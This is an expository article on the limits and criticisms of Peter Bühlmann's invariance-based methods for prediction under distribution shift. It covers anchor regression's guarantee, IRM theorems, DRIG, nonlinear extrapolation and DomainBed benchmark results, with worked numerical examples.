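# Limits and criticisms of Peter Bühlmann's invariance approach to robustness

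## What anchor regression guarantees, and what it assumes

Peter Bühlmann, a statistician at ETH Zürich, studies prediction under changing conditions. For example, a hospital group might fit a model to the records of ten hospitals and then use it in an eleventh, where the patients are older and the laboratory has different machines. Researchers call such a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on a distribution shift. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) minimizes the average error on the pooled training data but does not limit the error after a shift.

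Since 2016 Bühlmann and co-authors, among them Jonas Peters, Nicolai Meinshausen and Dominik Rothenhäusler, have built methods that use data gathered under several sets of conditions, find what stays the same across them, and base predictions on that. They call the stable property invariance. Anchor regression is their best-known method for prediction, and it comes with a theorem on the largest error a user should expect. Much of the published criticism of invariance concerns Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), a related machine-learning method that Martin Arjovsky and co-authors proposed in 2019. Whether a given criticism also applies to Bühlmann's method depends on what the anchor regression theorem covers.

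### Environments and Invariant Causal Prediction

An environment is a group of data from one set of conditions, such as one hospital, experiment or country. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2020), the task is to predict an outcome in a large set of environments after seeing only a few of them. The goal is a low worst-case risk, which is the largest expected error across all the environments in the set.

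Suppose the outcome Y equals some function of its direct causes plus noise. If a new environment changes those causes by any amount but leaves the equation for Y alone, a predictor that uses the equation does as well as before, because its only error is still the noise. A predictor that relies on some other correlate of Y, such as a symptom, has no such guarantee. Bühlmann requires that the environment neither act directly on the outcome nor change the mechanism that leads from inputs to outcome. Over all environments that meet both conditions, the causal coefficients have the lowest worst-case risk.

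The idea that causal relationships stay the same across environments goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in the 1940s. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen reversed the reasoning with Invariant Causal Prediction (ICP), which uses invariance to find causes. For each subset of the inputs, ICP tests whether the distribution of the outcome given those inputs is the same in every training environment. It keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed. If the significance level of the tests is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that everything ICP keeps is a direct cause of the outcome. This holds even when the environments barely differ, but then many subsets pass and ICP keeps few inputs or none, because those subsets have little or nothing in common.

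The drawback is that ICP finds few effects. Bühlmann's review describes a test on the expression levels of 6,170 yeast genes, with 160 measurements of ordinary yeast and 1,479 of strains that each lacked one gene. ICP returned only eight significant genes, but six of them were true strong effects.

The conditions are also demanding. Bühlmann thinks their most prominent violation is a hidden confounder, an unmeasured variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome. For example, unrecorded severity of illness could raise both the number of blood tests a patient gets and the patient's risk of death. With hidden confounders, ICP keeps only the weaker guarantee that the variables it finds are direct or indirect causes. If the environments act on the outcome itself, then with enough data every subset fails and ICP returns an empty list, which contains no false causes but can't be used for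 prediction.

### From least squares to anchor regression

Anchor regression gives up on finding causes and aims at prediction alone. Two older methods mark out the ground.

Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error on the pooled training data. A hidden confounder biases those coefficients as estimates of causal effects, because the regression attributes the confounder's effect to the inputs. In *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) give the bias for a linear model as Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, where X is the inputs, H is the hidden confounder and δ is its effect on the outcome.

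Instrumental variables regression removes the bias by using an instrument, which is a variable that affects the inputs, affects the outcome only through them, and is unrelated to the hidden confounder. If a change in the instrument raises X by one unit and Y by two, then X must have an effect of two on Y. The standard estimator, two-stage least squares, applies this logic to many variables.

Valid instruments are hard to find. The label "hospital 7", for example, probably affects the outcome by many routes, including unrecorded ones. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires little of an anchor variable except that it come from outside the system. *Distributional anchor regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2022) likewise allows the anchor to directly influence the outcome, the inputs and the hidden confounders. Under these weaker assumptions,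 the analyst can no longer interpret the coefficients as causal effects.

The method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xb))²] + γ · E[(P_A(Y − Xb))²].

Here Y − Xb is the prediction error, and P_A gives the part of it that a linear function of the anchors A can predict. The first term is the squared error left after removing that part, and the second is the squared error of that part, weighted by γ. When the anchors are environment labels, the second term penalizes the mean error in each environment. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) describes the method as a penalty on differences between the environments' mean residuals. The penalty is meant to catch a model that guesses 3 too high in one hospital and 3 too low in another, errors that cancel when averaged.

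Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the total squared error, so the result is ordinary least squares.
- At γ = 0 the mean errors of the environments drop out. The fit uses only variation within environments, which statisticians call partialling out, or adjusting for, the anchors.
- As γ goes to infinity the result approaches two-stage least squares. If the anchors happen to be valid instruments, and there are enough of them, this is the causal coefficient.

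Anchor regression is easy to compute. One multiplies the anchor-related part of the data by √γ, leaves the rest alone, and runs least squares on the result. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest thinking of this as least squares on artificially perturbed data. The guarantee about prediction is new, but Martin Emil Jakobsen pointed out to them that the formula coincides with the k-class estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s to estimate causal effects.

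### The theorem and its assumptions

The guarantee needs a model of how the data arise. Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the inputs, the outcome and the hidden variables follow linear equations,

(X, Y, H) = B · (X, Y, H) + ε + M · A,

where B holds the effects of the variables on one another, ε is noise, and the matrix M records how far each anchor pushes each variable. In a new environment, an outside push v takes the place of M · A. They call this a shift intervention: it adds an amount to one or more variables, the effect travels through the system, and the equations stay as they were.

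Theorem 1 then gives an exact equality. For any coefficients b, the anchor regression objective on the training data equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v in the set

C^γ = { v : v vᵀ ⪯ γ · M E[A Aᵀ] Mᵀ }.

The set contains shifts in the directions in which the anchors shifted the training data, up to a strength set by γ. Because γ multiplies the squared size of a shift, γ = 5 covers shifts up to about 2.24 times as large as the typical one in training. Since the equality holds for every b, the coefficients that minimize the objective also minimize the worst-case risk.

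The proof starts from the fact that, in a linear system, the prediction error is a weighted sum of the noise and the push, w·ε + w·v, with weights w that depend on b. Noise and push are uncorrelated, so the expected squared error is a fixed noise part plus (w·v)². The largest value of (w·v)² within the set is γ times the average of (w·MA)² in training. The penalty applies to exactly this w·MA, the part of the training error that the anchors predict.

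Everything rests on these assumptions:

1. The anchors come from outside. Nothing in the system influences them, and they are independent of the noise.
2. The equations are linear, including those for the hidden variables. Feedback loops are allowed as long as the system has a unique equilibrium.
3. New environments differ from the old ones by additive shifts only. A hospital where a drug works differently has a different B, and the theorem does not apply to it. Nor does it apply where the noise changes its distribution.
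4. The strength of the shift stays within the bound that γ sets.
5. The shift goes in a direction in which the anchors moved the training data.

An analyst can examine linearity in the training data, and can often defend the assumption that a label such as a date or a site comes from outside the system. The last three items are claims about the future, which training data cannot confirm. For the strength, the user has to pick γ, and Bühlmann (2020) writes in *Rejoinder*, his reply to discussants, that he has "no fully satisfactory proposal yet" for doing so. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) continues the work on which shifts to guard against.

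The restriction on directions can rule out shifts in a variable that moved in training. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a case with a single anchor that shifts one input by 1 and the hidden confounder by 2. The theorem then covers only shifts of both variables in that ratio, not a shift of the input alone. With a second anchor that shifts only the input, the theorem would also cover shifts in any other ratio. More anchors therefore cover more kinds of shift, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that anchors for shifts that never occur make the predictions needlessly cautious.

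Anchor regression also has a guarantee that doesn't require a causal model. If inputs, outcome and anchors are jointly Gaussian, its objective equals a quantile of the expected squared error given the anchors. Setting γ to about 3.84, the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, minimizes the 95% quantile of that error. The guarantee replaces the structural equations with the strong assumption that the data are Gaussian, and it concerns conditions that the training distribution already contains.

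Both results treat the training distribution as known. For finite data, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a bound on the excess worst-case risk, assuming discrete anchors, Gaussian noise and a version of the method that weights every environment equally. The bound shrinks as the smallest environment grows, so one hospital with very little data can make the estimate unreliable.

### A worked example

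The paper's second example shows both how the guarantee works and where it stops. A coin flip sets the anchor A to +1 or −1. The hidden confounder H is pure noise, and

X = A + H + noise,
Y = X + 2H + noise,

with every noise term (and H) of variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, and A is a valid instrument.

For a predictor bX, the error works out as (1 − b)A + (3 − b)H + (1 − b) · noise + noise. The objective is therefore (1 + γ)(1 − b)² + (3 − b)² + 1, and the minimizing coefficient is (4 + γ)/(2 + γ). Least squares gives 1.67, anchor regression with γ = 5 gives 1.29, and instrumental variables regression gives 1. (The bias formula of Bühlmann and Ćevid agrees: the variance of X is 3, its covariance with H is 1, the effect of H is 2, so least squares is off by 2/3.)

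The mean squared errors below are calculations from the paper's equations, not figures that Rothenhäusler and colleagues report.

| Change in the new environment | Least squares (b = 1.67) | Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | Instrumental variables (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X shifts by 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5.00 |
| X shifts by 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| H shifts by 3 | 19.2 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

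The set for γ = 5 includes shifts in X of up to 2.24. At a shift of 1.8, anchor regression does best of the three. Its error is at most 4.43 anywhere in the set, and no other coefficient has a lower worst-case error there. At a shift of 10, far outside the set, anchor regression still does much better than least squares, but the causal coefficient, which is unaffected by shifts in X of any size, is easily the best. Least squares is the best of the three for shifts in X below about 1.5, and the causal coefficient is best only above about 3.5.

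The last row is the problem case. The anchor never moved H, so the training data contain no information about the effect of a shift in H. The order of the methods reverses, and more regularization does more harm. In the error formula, a shift in X drops out when b = 1, while a shift in H drops out when b = 3. Raising γ moves the coefficient toward 1 and therefore away from 3.

Anchor regression can cope with shifts in hidden variables if the training environments also varied in the direction of the shift. Suppose the coin flip had acted on H instead of X, with everything else the same. The coefficient for γ = 5 becomes 2.71, and the same shift of 3 in H now produces an error of 4.76, against 7.22 for least squares and still 41 for the causal coefficient. (These figures are again calculated, from the altered equations.) Later theorems address unseen directions, meaning combinations of variables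 that did not shift in training but do shift in use.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge much of this, though they warn mainly about causal coefficients. They argue that the causal coefficient is needlessly cautious when shifts are small. In the example, its error on the training data is 5, compared with 3.67 for least squares, in exchange for protection against enormous shifts that may never happen. The abstract of the journal version, *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2021), presents this excess caution as the motivation for the method. They also warn that causal coefficients offer no protection against shifts of any size in the outcome or the hidden confounder. In their example of a shifted confounder, the causal coefficient did worse than least squares, partialling out and anchor regression at every size of shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) argues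 more generally that unobserved confounders disrupt the relations that invariance methods need.

The authors also advise against simply taking γ to infinity, since the direction and strength of shifts usually change somewhat between training and use. This advice is sound, but the last row of the table suggests it is too mild, because even a moderate γ can be worse than none when the shift is in a new direction.

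### Shifting a variable versus fixing it

All of this concerns shifts that add something to a variable. In *Comment*, a published discussion of Bühlmann's review, the statistician Vanessa Didelez (2021) raised the question of other kinds of change. In his rejoinder, Bühlmann credits Didelez with the point that the type of intervention matters for prediction. The usual type in causal inference is the do-intervention, which fixes a variable at a chosen value so that whatever used to influence it no longer does. For example, if a hospital's patients arrive with blood pressure ten points higher, that is something like a shift, while putting every patient on the same dose, whatever their condition, is a do-intervention.

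If X in the worked example is fixed at 1.8 for everyone, instead of having 1.8 added to it, the same equations give errors of 6.44 for least squares, 5.26 for anchor regression with γ = 5, and 5.00 for the causal coefficient. The causal coefficient now has the lowest error, whereas anchor regression had the lowest under the shift. Coefficients above 1 helped under the shift because X carried information about H, which it no longer does once it is fixed. Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it requires a shift that is unrelated to the noise, and fixing X means cancelling its noise.

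Bühlmann accepts the point. He writes that shift interventions are "very different from do-interventions" and that perturbation might be a better word for them, since they leave the causal graph unchanged. A do-intervention changes the graph and has a strong decoupling effect. He says the choice of model depends on the application, and he asks analysts to consider where each is a reasonable approximation. He also notes that ICP works for a large class of intervention models but does not allow direct interventions on the outcome. Anchor regression does, provided the intervention is a shift and the training anchors already shifted the outcome in the same way. This is a fair qualification, but the user must still judge, without help from the theorem, whether the next environment will shift the variables or set their values.

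## What theorems show about too few environments, new directions and nonlinearity

The strongest theoretical criticism of invariance methods concerns IRM. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM picks the wrong predictor when there are too few environments, and that with nonlinear features a predictor can pass IRM's test almost perfectly and still fail on new data. Neither proof covers anchor regression, but later theorems show that it has related limits.

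### The IRM objective and its linear threshold

IRM is meant for data such as photographs, where the useful variables (an animal's shape, the background) are not columns in a table and a model has to compute them from pixels. It looks for a feature map Φ and a classifier β on top of the features that

minimize the average of R_e(Φ, β) over the training environments e,
subject to: β minimizes R_e(Φ, ·) in every environment e.

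R_e is the expected error in environment e. The constraint means that refitting the classifier in any single environment would not reduce the error there. If cows stand on grass more often in one environment than in another, a classifier that relies on the background needs different weights in each, which violates the constraint. The constrained problem is hard to solve, so in practice IRM adds to the average error a penalty of λ times the squared gradient of R_e with respect to β.

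Rosenfeld and colleagues study this objective in a simple model. The label y is +1 or −1. Invariant features are Gaussian with mean y·μ_c, the same in every environment. Environmental features are Gaussian, and their mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² depend on the environment. The predictor's input is a function of all these features that loses no information. The data are unlimited, so any failure comes from the objective itself. The target is the best predictor that uses only the invariant features.

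For linear functions, if the environments outnumber the environmental features, every solution that meets the constraint uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. If they don't, and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some solution that uses environmental features also meets the constraint and has a lower training error than the target, so IRM selects a predictor that relies on environmental features.

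An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose two environmental features have variance 1 and, when the label is +1, means (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. For a single Gaussian feature with mean ±m and variance s², the best weight is 2m/s². The first feature needs a weight of 6 in one environment and 2 in the other, and the second feature needs the reverse, so using them separately violates the constraint. Their sum has mean 4 and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 4 in both and it looks invariant. In a new environment with means (−3, 1), the sum has mean −2 and tends to predict the wrong label. A third training environment with means (2, 1) would have ruled out the sum and every other combination of the two features.

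A combination of environmental features with weights p looks invariant if p·μ_e = c·σ_e² with the same constant c in every training environment. With 100 environmental features and 5 environments, there are 5 equations in 101 unknowns (the weights and c), which leaves 96 dimensions free. Each additional environment removes one of these dimensions.

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the number of environments is below the threshold, a predictor that uses *only* environmental features can meet the constraint. This predictor beats the target in every training environment where the false signal is strong enough relative to the true one. Arjovsky and co-authors had already shown that an invariant linear solution generalizes given enough environments, but their result requires somewhat more environments and does not cover what happens with fewer.

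### A predictor that looks invariant only on the training data

Having enough training environments solves the problem in the linear case, but with nonlinear features, training environments help only if they come close to covering all the environments that might occur. The proof constructs a bad predictor using balls around the means of the environmental features in the training environments, large enough to contain nearly all the training data. Inside the balls, the feature map outputs only the invariant features, so the predictor matches the target. Outside them, it outputs all the features, so the predictor matches ERM.

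As an example, take 100 environmental features of variance 1 and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance of a point from its mean. The theorem then implies that at most about 4 in a million training points fall outside the balls. The IRM penalty depends on the square of that fraction, so it is close to zero, and an analyst would need an enormous sample to notice a difference from the target.

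On distant test data, the predictor behaves like ERM. With five training environments, the bound guarantees about 95% agreement with ERM once the new mean is 34 noise standard deviations from the training means, or 3.4 in each of the 100 features. Both figures are calculated from the theorem's formulas. The shift is large, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that training environments drawn at random from a Gaussian would already be separated by distances of that order. If the new environment also reverses the correlations strongly enough, and ERM did reasonably well in every training environment, the predictor's error rate can exceed 97%, far worse than guessing.

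The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the penalized objective, which rules out a guarantee based on the objective alone. It doesn't show that training a neural network would find this predictor, and a feature map that switches behavior at the edge of a ball would be an odd function to learn. Corollaries extend the results to several variants of IRM, including those that penalize differences in error between environments.

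### How much of this applies to anchor regression

Both proofs concern classification from unobserved features, whereas anchor regression and ICP work with measured inputs, such as blood pressure or gene expression. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that results from causal inference do allow formal guarantees for methods whose inputs are fully or partly observed.

Anchor regression also has a more limited goal than IRM, which is supposed to find a predictor that works in every environment, however extreme. Theorem 1 of Rothenhäusler and colleagues covers only shifts of bounded strength in directions present in the training data. The theorem holds even with two environments, but it then covers a very narrow set of shifts.

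The number of environments still matters for anchor regression. When the anchors are environment labels, the penalty uses only the environments' means, and k means differ from one another in at most k − 1 directions. Ten hospitals therefore give protection in at most nine directions. If a model has 30 inputs and an outcome, that leaves at least 22 directions unprotected, before counting hidden variables. Adding or removing one environment changes the number of protected directions by at most one, whereas IRM loses its guarantee at a threshold number of environments.

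### The cost of a shift in an unseen direction

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculated what happens in those unprotected directions. In their linear model, a hidden confounder may link the inputs' noise to the outcome's, and each environment adds a shift to the inputs but not to the outcome or the confounder. The model is therefore narrower than that of Rothenhäusler and colleagues and leaves out cases like the shifted confounder in the worked example.

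Suppose no training hospital had unusual creatinine readings, but the new hospital's machine reads high. In the training data, creatinine predicts the outcome partly because it affects the outcome and partly because both reflect how ill the patient is. Since creatinine never shifted, we cannot separate these two sources of the association using the training data. Many values of the true coefficient fit that data equally well, and each implies a different error in the new hospital.

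Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over all the models that fit. They assume a limit on the size of the true coefficients. This leaves a number C, the largest size that the undetermined part can have. Let τ bound the squared size of the shift in unseen directions, just as γ scales the bound on the seen ones. The worst-case risk of a predictor with coefficients b is then

τ · (C + ‖b_unseen‖)² + (the risk that anchor regression minimizes),

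where ‖b_unseen‖ is the size of the weight that b puts on the unseen directions. The first term has a simple explanation. A shift causes an error in proportion to the gap between the true coefficient and the one in use. If the true coefficient can lie anywhere between −C and C, the largest possible gap is C plus the size of the weight.

Anchor regression does not account for this term when setting b, so its worst-case risk grows linearly in τ with slope (C + ‖b_unseen‖)². Because τ bounds the squared size of the shift, doubling the shift quadruples the term. The worst-case risk of ordinary least squares also grows linearly in τ. Raising γ changes the weight on the unseen directions but generally does not remove it. If C is 1 and anchor regression puts a weight of 0.5 on the new direction, its slope is 2.25, while a predictor with no weight there has a slope of 1. No method can have a slope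 below C², because that part comes from the missing information.

This is why the best predictor ignores unseen directions once shifts in them are large. Zero is the midpoint of the range from −C to C, so it minimizes the largest possible gap. Ignoring creatinine reduces accuracy somewhat on patients like those in the training data, and for small τ this loss outweighs the benefit. The best predictor then keeps part of the weight, and as τ goes to zero, anchor regression becomes optimal. When τ is above a threshold, the best weight is exactly zero. The threshold is higher when the unseen directions are more useful for prediction in the training data, and lower when C is larger.

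The advice to ignore these directions assumes that we know only the maximum size of the true coefficient. If a doctor knows that high creatinine can only raise the risk, the coefficient lies between 0 and C, and the midpoint of that range is not zero. Still, the formula makes precise, for any γ, a danger that Rothenhäusler and colleagues had mostly left to the user's judgment.

### DRIG uses changes in variance

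One response is to get more directions out of the same environments. Anchor regression looks only at means. If blood pressure is more variable in one hospital than in another but has the same average, anchor regression with hospital labels gains no protection from the difference. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed DRIG (Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients) to make use of it. DRIG minimizes

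L_min(b) + γ · Σ ω_e · (L_e(b) − L_min(b)),

where L_e is the mean squared error in environment e, L_min is the smallest of these errors, and the weights ω_e add up to 1. At γ = 0 this is least squares on the environment with the smallest error, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. If the environments differ only in their means, and one of them is unshifted, DRIG coincides with anchor regression.

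The guarantee has the same form as Theorem 1. DRIG minimizes the worst-case risk over all disturbances v with

E[v vᵀ] ⪯ S_0 + γ · Σ ω_e · (S_e − S_0).

S_e is the second moment of the noise in environment e, including whatever the environment adds, and environment 0 is a reference. Since a second moment contains the variance as well as the squared mean, a change in variance adds directions to the set. With two environments, one of them an unshifted reference, anchor regression covers a single direction. DRIG can cover all of them if the second environment perturbs every variable with some independent variation. (For two environments, Shen and colleagues also give a figure of two dimensions for anchor regression, which counts the reference environment's own mean.)

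Their first example has one input, whose true effect on the outcome is 2, and correlated noise that biases least squares upward. The second of two environments adds a random shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1 to the input, so most of the change is in the variance. The table gives figures calculated from their equations.

| Method | Coefficient | Squared error, no shift | Squared error, mean squared shift of 3.125 |
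|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 2.31 | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 2.24 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DRIG, γ = 5 | 2.12 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Causal coefficient | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column is at the edge of the set that DRIG covers at γ = 5. DRIG does best there, but it has a larger error than anchor regression when nothing shifts.

The theorem needs a reference environment whose noise has the smallest second moment in every direction. An experiment with an untreated control group may well have one. Data from several hospitals often won't, since one hospital may have less variation in age but more in blood pressure than another. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their own intensive-care data violate the assumption. They prove the same guarantee under weaker conditions, which they tested on 10,000 simulated sets of three environments. Each set had no reference environment,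 and two of its environments had weaker disturbances than the third. The conditions held in 3,480 sets. When the conditions fail, another theorem puts the DRIG objective between the worst-case risks for a smaller and a larger set of shifts, which is useful only if the two sets are close.

DRIG also assumes that the equations are linear and stay the same, and it does not protect against shifts in a direction in which neither the mean nor the variance changed. Kostin and colleagues derive results for DRIG analogous to those for anchor regression.

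### Choosing variables in nonlinear models

A second response, by researchers at Princeton and Peking University and Bühlmann, returns to ICP's original aim of finding the inputs whose relation to the outcome is stable, but does not assume linearity. In *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to predict the outcome. For each environment, they train another network to predict the first network's errors, using only the inputs that the first network uses. If any of these additional networks succeeds, the relation between those inputs and the outcome is not stable, and the method adds a penalty.

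This works if the environments differ enough. Whenever adding a set of inputs to the stable ones would bias a regression on the pooled data, the average outcome given that set must differ between at least two environments. Gu and colleagues call this condition minimal because, if it fails, a second set of inputs looks as stable as the right one, and only more environments can distinguish them.

Failure can occur when different environments give the same regression slope. Suppose a symptom equals s times the outcome plus noise, where s differs between environments and the outcome and noise each have variance 1. The slope of the outcome on the symptom is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 for both s = 2 and s = ½, even though the symptom responds four times as strongly in the first case. An exact coincidence of this kind has probability zero if the values of s come from a continuous distribution. Near-coincidences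 are a more practical worry, because the required penalty grows with the ratio of the bias to its variation across environments.

If the condition holds, two environments can be enough, even with many inputs. This doesn't contradict Rosenfeld and colleagues, because the method can only include or exclude each measured input. In the two-feature example above, the sum passed IRM's test because IRM could combine the features. A method that can only keep or drop each one, and that tests the resulting regression in full, would have rejected both features.

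Gu and colleagues' main causal result excludes hidden confounders, though an extension allows one confounder that does not affect the other direct causes of the outcome. Their guarantee for a new environment assumes that the environment changes only inputs that also changed in training, which resembles anchor regression's restriction to directions seen in training. They also note that no fast algorithm can solve the selection problem in general, so they use an approximation.

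Neither paper replies directly to Rosenfeld and colleagues. Shen and colleagues compare DRIG with IRM in an appendix. IRM requires the gradient of the error to be zero in every environment, and with a hidden confounder the causal coefficient does not meet this condition. DRIG requires only that the weighted average of the gradients match the gradient in the reference environment, which the causal coefficient can satisfy. The appendix does not discuss the threshold or the nonlinear theorem, and the paper does not cite Rosenfeld and colleagues. Gu and colleagues do cite their work, as a reason to doubt that IRM improves on ERM. They concede the main point for learned features, that even linear ones require at least as many environments as there are features to be learned. For flexible nonlinear features, they conjecture that no finite number of environments may suffice.

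### Nonlinear functions outside the range of the data

Even a method that has found the right inputs has to predict at values absent from its training data. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) shows when this is possible. Jonas Peters, who co-authored ICP and anchor regression, also co-authored this paper.

If new environments keep the inputs within the range of the training data, it is enough to know the causal function on that range and to restrict how the environments may alter the inputs. Christiansen and colleagues show why the restriction is needed with a linear model in which the training data fully determine the causal coefficient, but a new environment may change how the hidden confounder enters the input. Any other coefficient can then predict arbitrarily badly, and we can't tell from the training data how badly.

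If new environments take the inputs outside the training range, we must also assume that any two candidate functions that agree on that range agree everywhere. Linear functions meet this assumption when the training inputs vary in every direction, but flexible functions do not. For example, two smooth curves can agree for every patient aged 20 to 80 and differ greatly at 95. Christiansen and colleagues show that the assumption is necessary as well as sufficient for sufficiently flexible function classes. Their method, NILE, meets it by assuming that the function continues as a straight line beyond the data.

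The bad predictor in the nonlinear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues matches the target where there are training data and departs from it elsewhere. Their proof is about IRM, but any nonlinear version of anchor regression or DRIG would face the same difficulty. The linear versions extrapolate by assuming linearity, which an analyst can check only within the range of the data.

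## Benchmarks that compare invariance methods with ordinary training

The theorems show how an invariance method can fail, but not how often it does worse than ERM on real data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the best-known comparison, an image classification testbed called DomainBed, and reported that carefully tuned ERM did about as well as eight specialized methods, including IRM. The first release included neither ICP nor anchor regression, so its results are only indirect evidence about Bühlmann's work.

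### DomainBed

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, each divided into several environments, which machine-learning researchers call domains. One of them, PACS, shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In each run, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings for each method and hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

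They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of the data from every training domain and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the pool.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, repeats this for each, and picks the setting with the highest average.
- Test-domain validation picks the setting that does best on data from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not regard this as a valid way to run a benchmark, since it uses data that a real user would not have.

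| Settings chosen on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training domains | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. IRM's deficit in the first row comes mostly from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the other six datasets, the published scores average 71.1% for IRM and 71.3% for ERM.

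These figures come from the July 2020 version. In the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) tested 14 algorithms and trained 58,000 models, again without ICP or anchor regression. With settings chosen on the training domains, ERM averaged 66.6% and IRM 65.4%. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of the features across domains, had the highest average, 67.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeat the claim that no method beats ERM by more than one point, but in their own results under leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. They also found that replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any specialized method added.

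### Why Colored MNIST is different

IRM's one clear win is on Colored MNIST, a dataset of colored handwritten digits that Arjovsky and co-authors built to illustrate IRM. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. In two of the three domains, color matches the label more often than shape does, but in the third it usually points to the wrong label. A model trained on the first two therefore learns to use color and does much worse than guessing on the third. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracy of 10.5% or less on the third domain for ERM and the other DomainBed methods.

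Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that in the other six datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not their labels, so a sketch of a dog is still labeled as a dog. In Colored MNIST, the relation between image and label changes, which is the problem IRM is meant to solve.

The same feature explains why IRM outperforms ordinary training only when it can use the test domain to choose its settings. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports that validation accuracy and test accuracy are negatively correlated on this dataset. Models that use color score higher in validation on the training domains, so choosing settings by that score tends to select versions of IRM whose penalty is too weak to matter. Validating on a left-out domain doesn't help either, because with one of the three domains held out for testing and another for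 validation, IRM trains on a single domain and its constraint has no second domain to compare. IRM can find a predictor that mostly uses shape, but a user without labels from the new domain can't reliably tell which setting produces it.

### The choice of γ

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Every such rule rests on an assumption about how new domains relate to old ones, and they think a method's inventors should state that assumption.

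Using DomainBed's first rule to choose γ in anchor regression would defeat the purpose of the method. The rule selects the coefficients with the lowest average error on validation data pooled from the training environments. With enough data, those are the coefficients for γ = 1, which is ordinary least squares. Anyone who wants protection against larger shifts has to choose γ in some other way.

In his rejoinder, Bühlmann makes two tentative suggestions. The first is to set γ to the strength of the shifts that the user wants to protect against, relative to the differences already present in the training data. If a hospital group expects a new hospital to deviate twice as far as its current ones typically do, it would set γ to 4, the square of 2. This assumes that the anchors come from outside the system and that the user has some idea of how large future shifts will be. A doctor or hospital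 manager can at least argue about whether "twice as far" is reasonable, which is hard to do with the penalty weight in IRM.

His second suggestion is to leave out one environment at a time and pick the γ with the smallest worst-case error across the left-out environments. Bühlmann notes that this assumes the new environment lies within the range of those already observed. DomainBed's similar rule averages over the left-out domains and assumes that old and new domains are drawn from a common distribution. Taking the worst case fits the aim of anchor regression better, but it can let a single unusual hospital determine γ. The rule also needs at least three environments, because leaving out one of two means fitting the model to a single environment, where the anchor is constant and every γ gives the same result.

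The two suggestions can easily lead to different values of γ, since the first allows for shifts beyond anything in the training data and the second does not. Bühlmann also mentions work by Jakobsen and Peters on choosing γ, but they aim at accurate estimates of causal effects, which may require a different value than prediction does.

I think these suggestions largely meet the demand to state a rule and its assumption. The user can't test the assumption in advance, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say the same about the assumptions of every method, including ERM.

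### Causal features in tabular data

Images differ greatly from the data for which Bühlmann's group designed its methods. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) used tables of named variables instead. They tested whether models that use only the causes of an outcome do better in new domains, on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

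The researchers sorted each task's features by hand, consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They classed a feature as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A larger "arguably causal" set added features whose effect is plausible but uncertain, or which may both affect the outcome and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features included education and former smoking, and the larger set added obesity and diet. The researchers classed high blood pressure as an effect of the disease.

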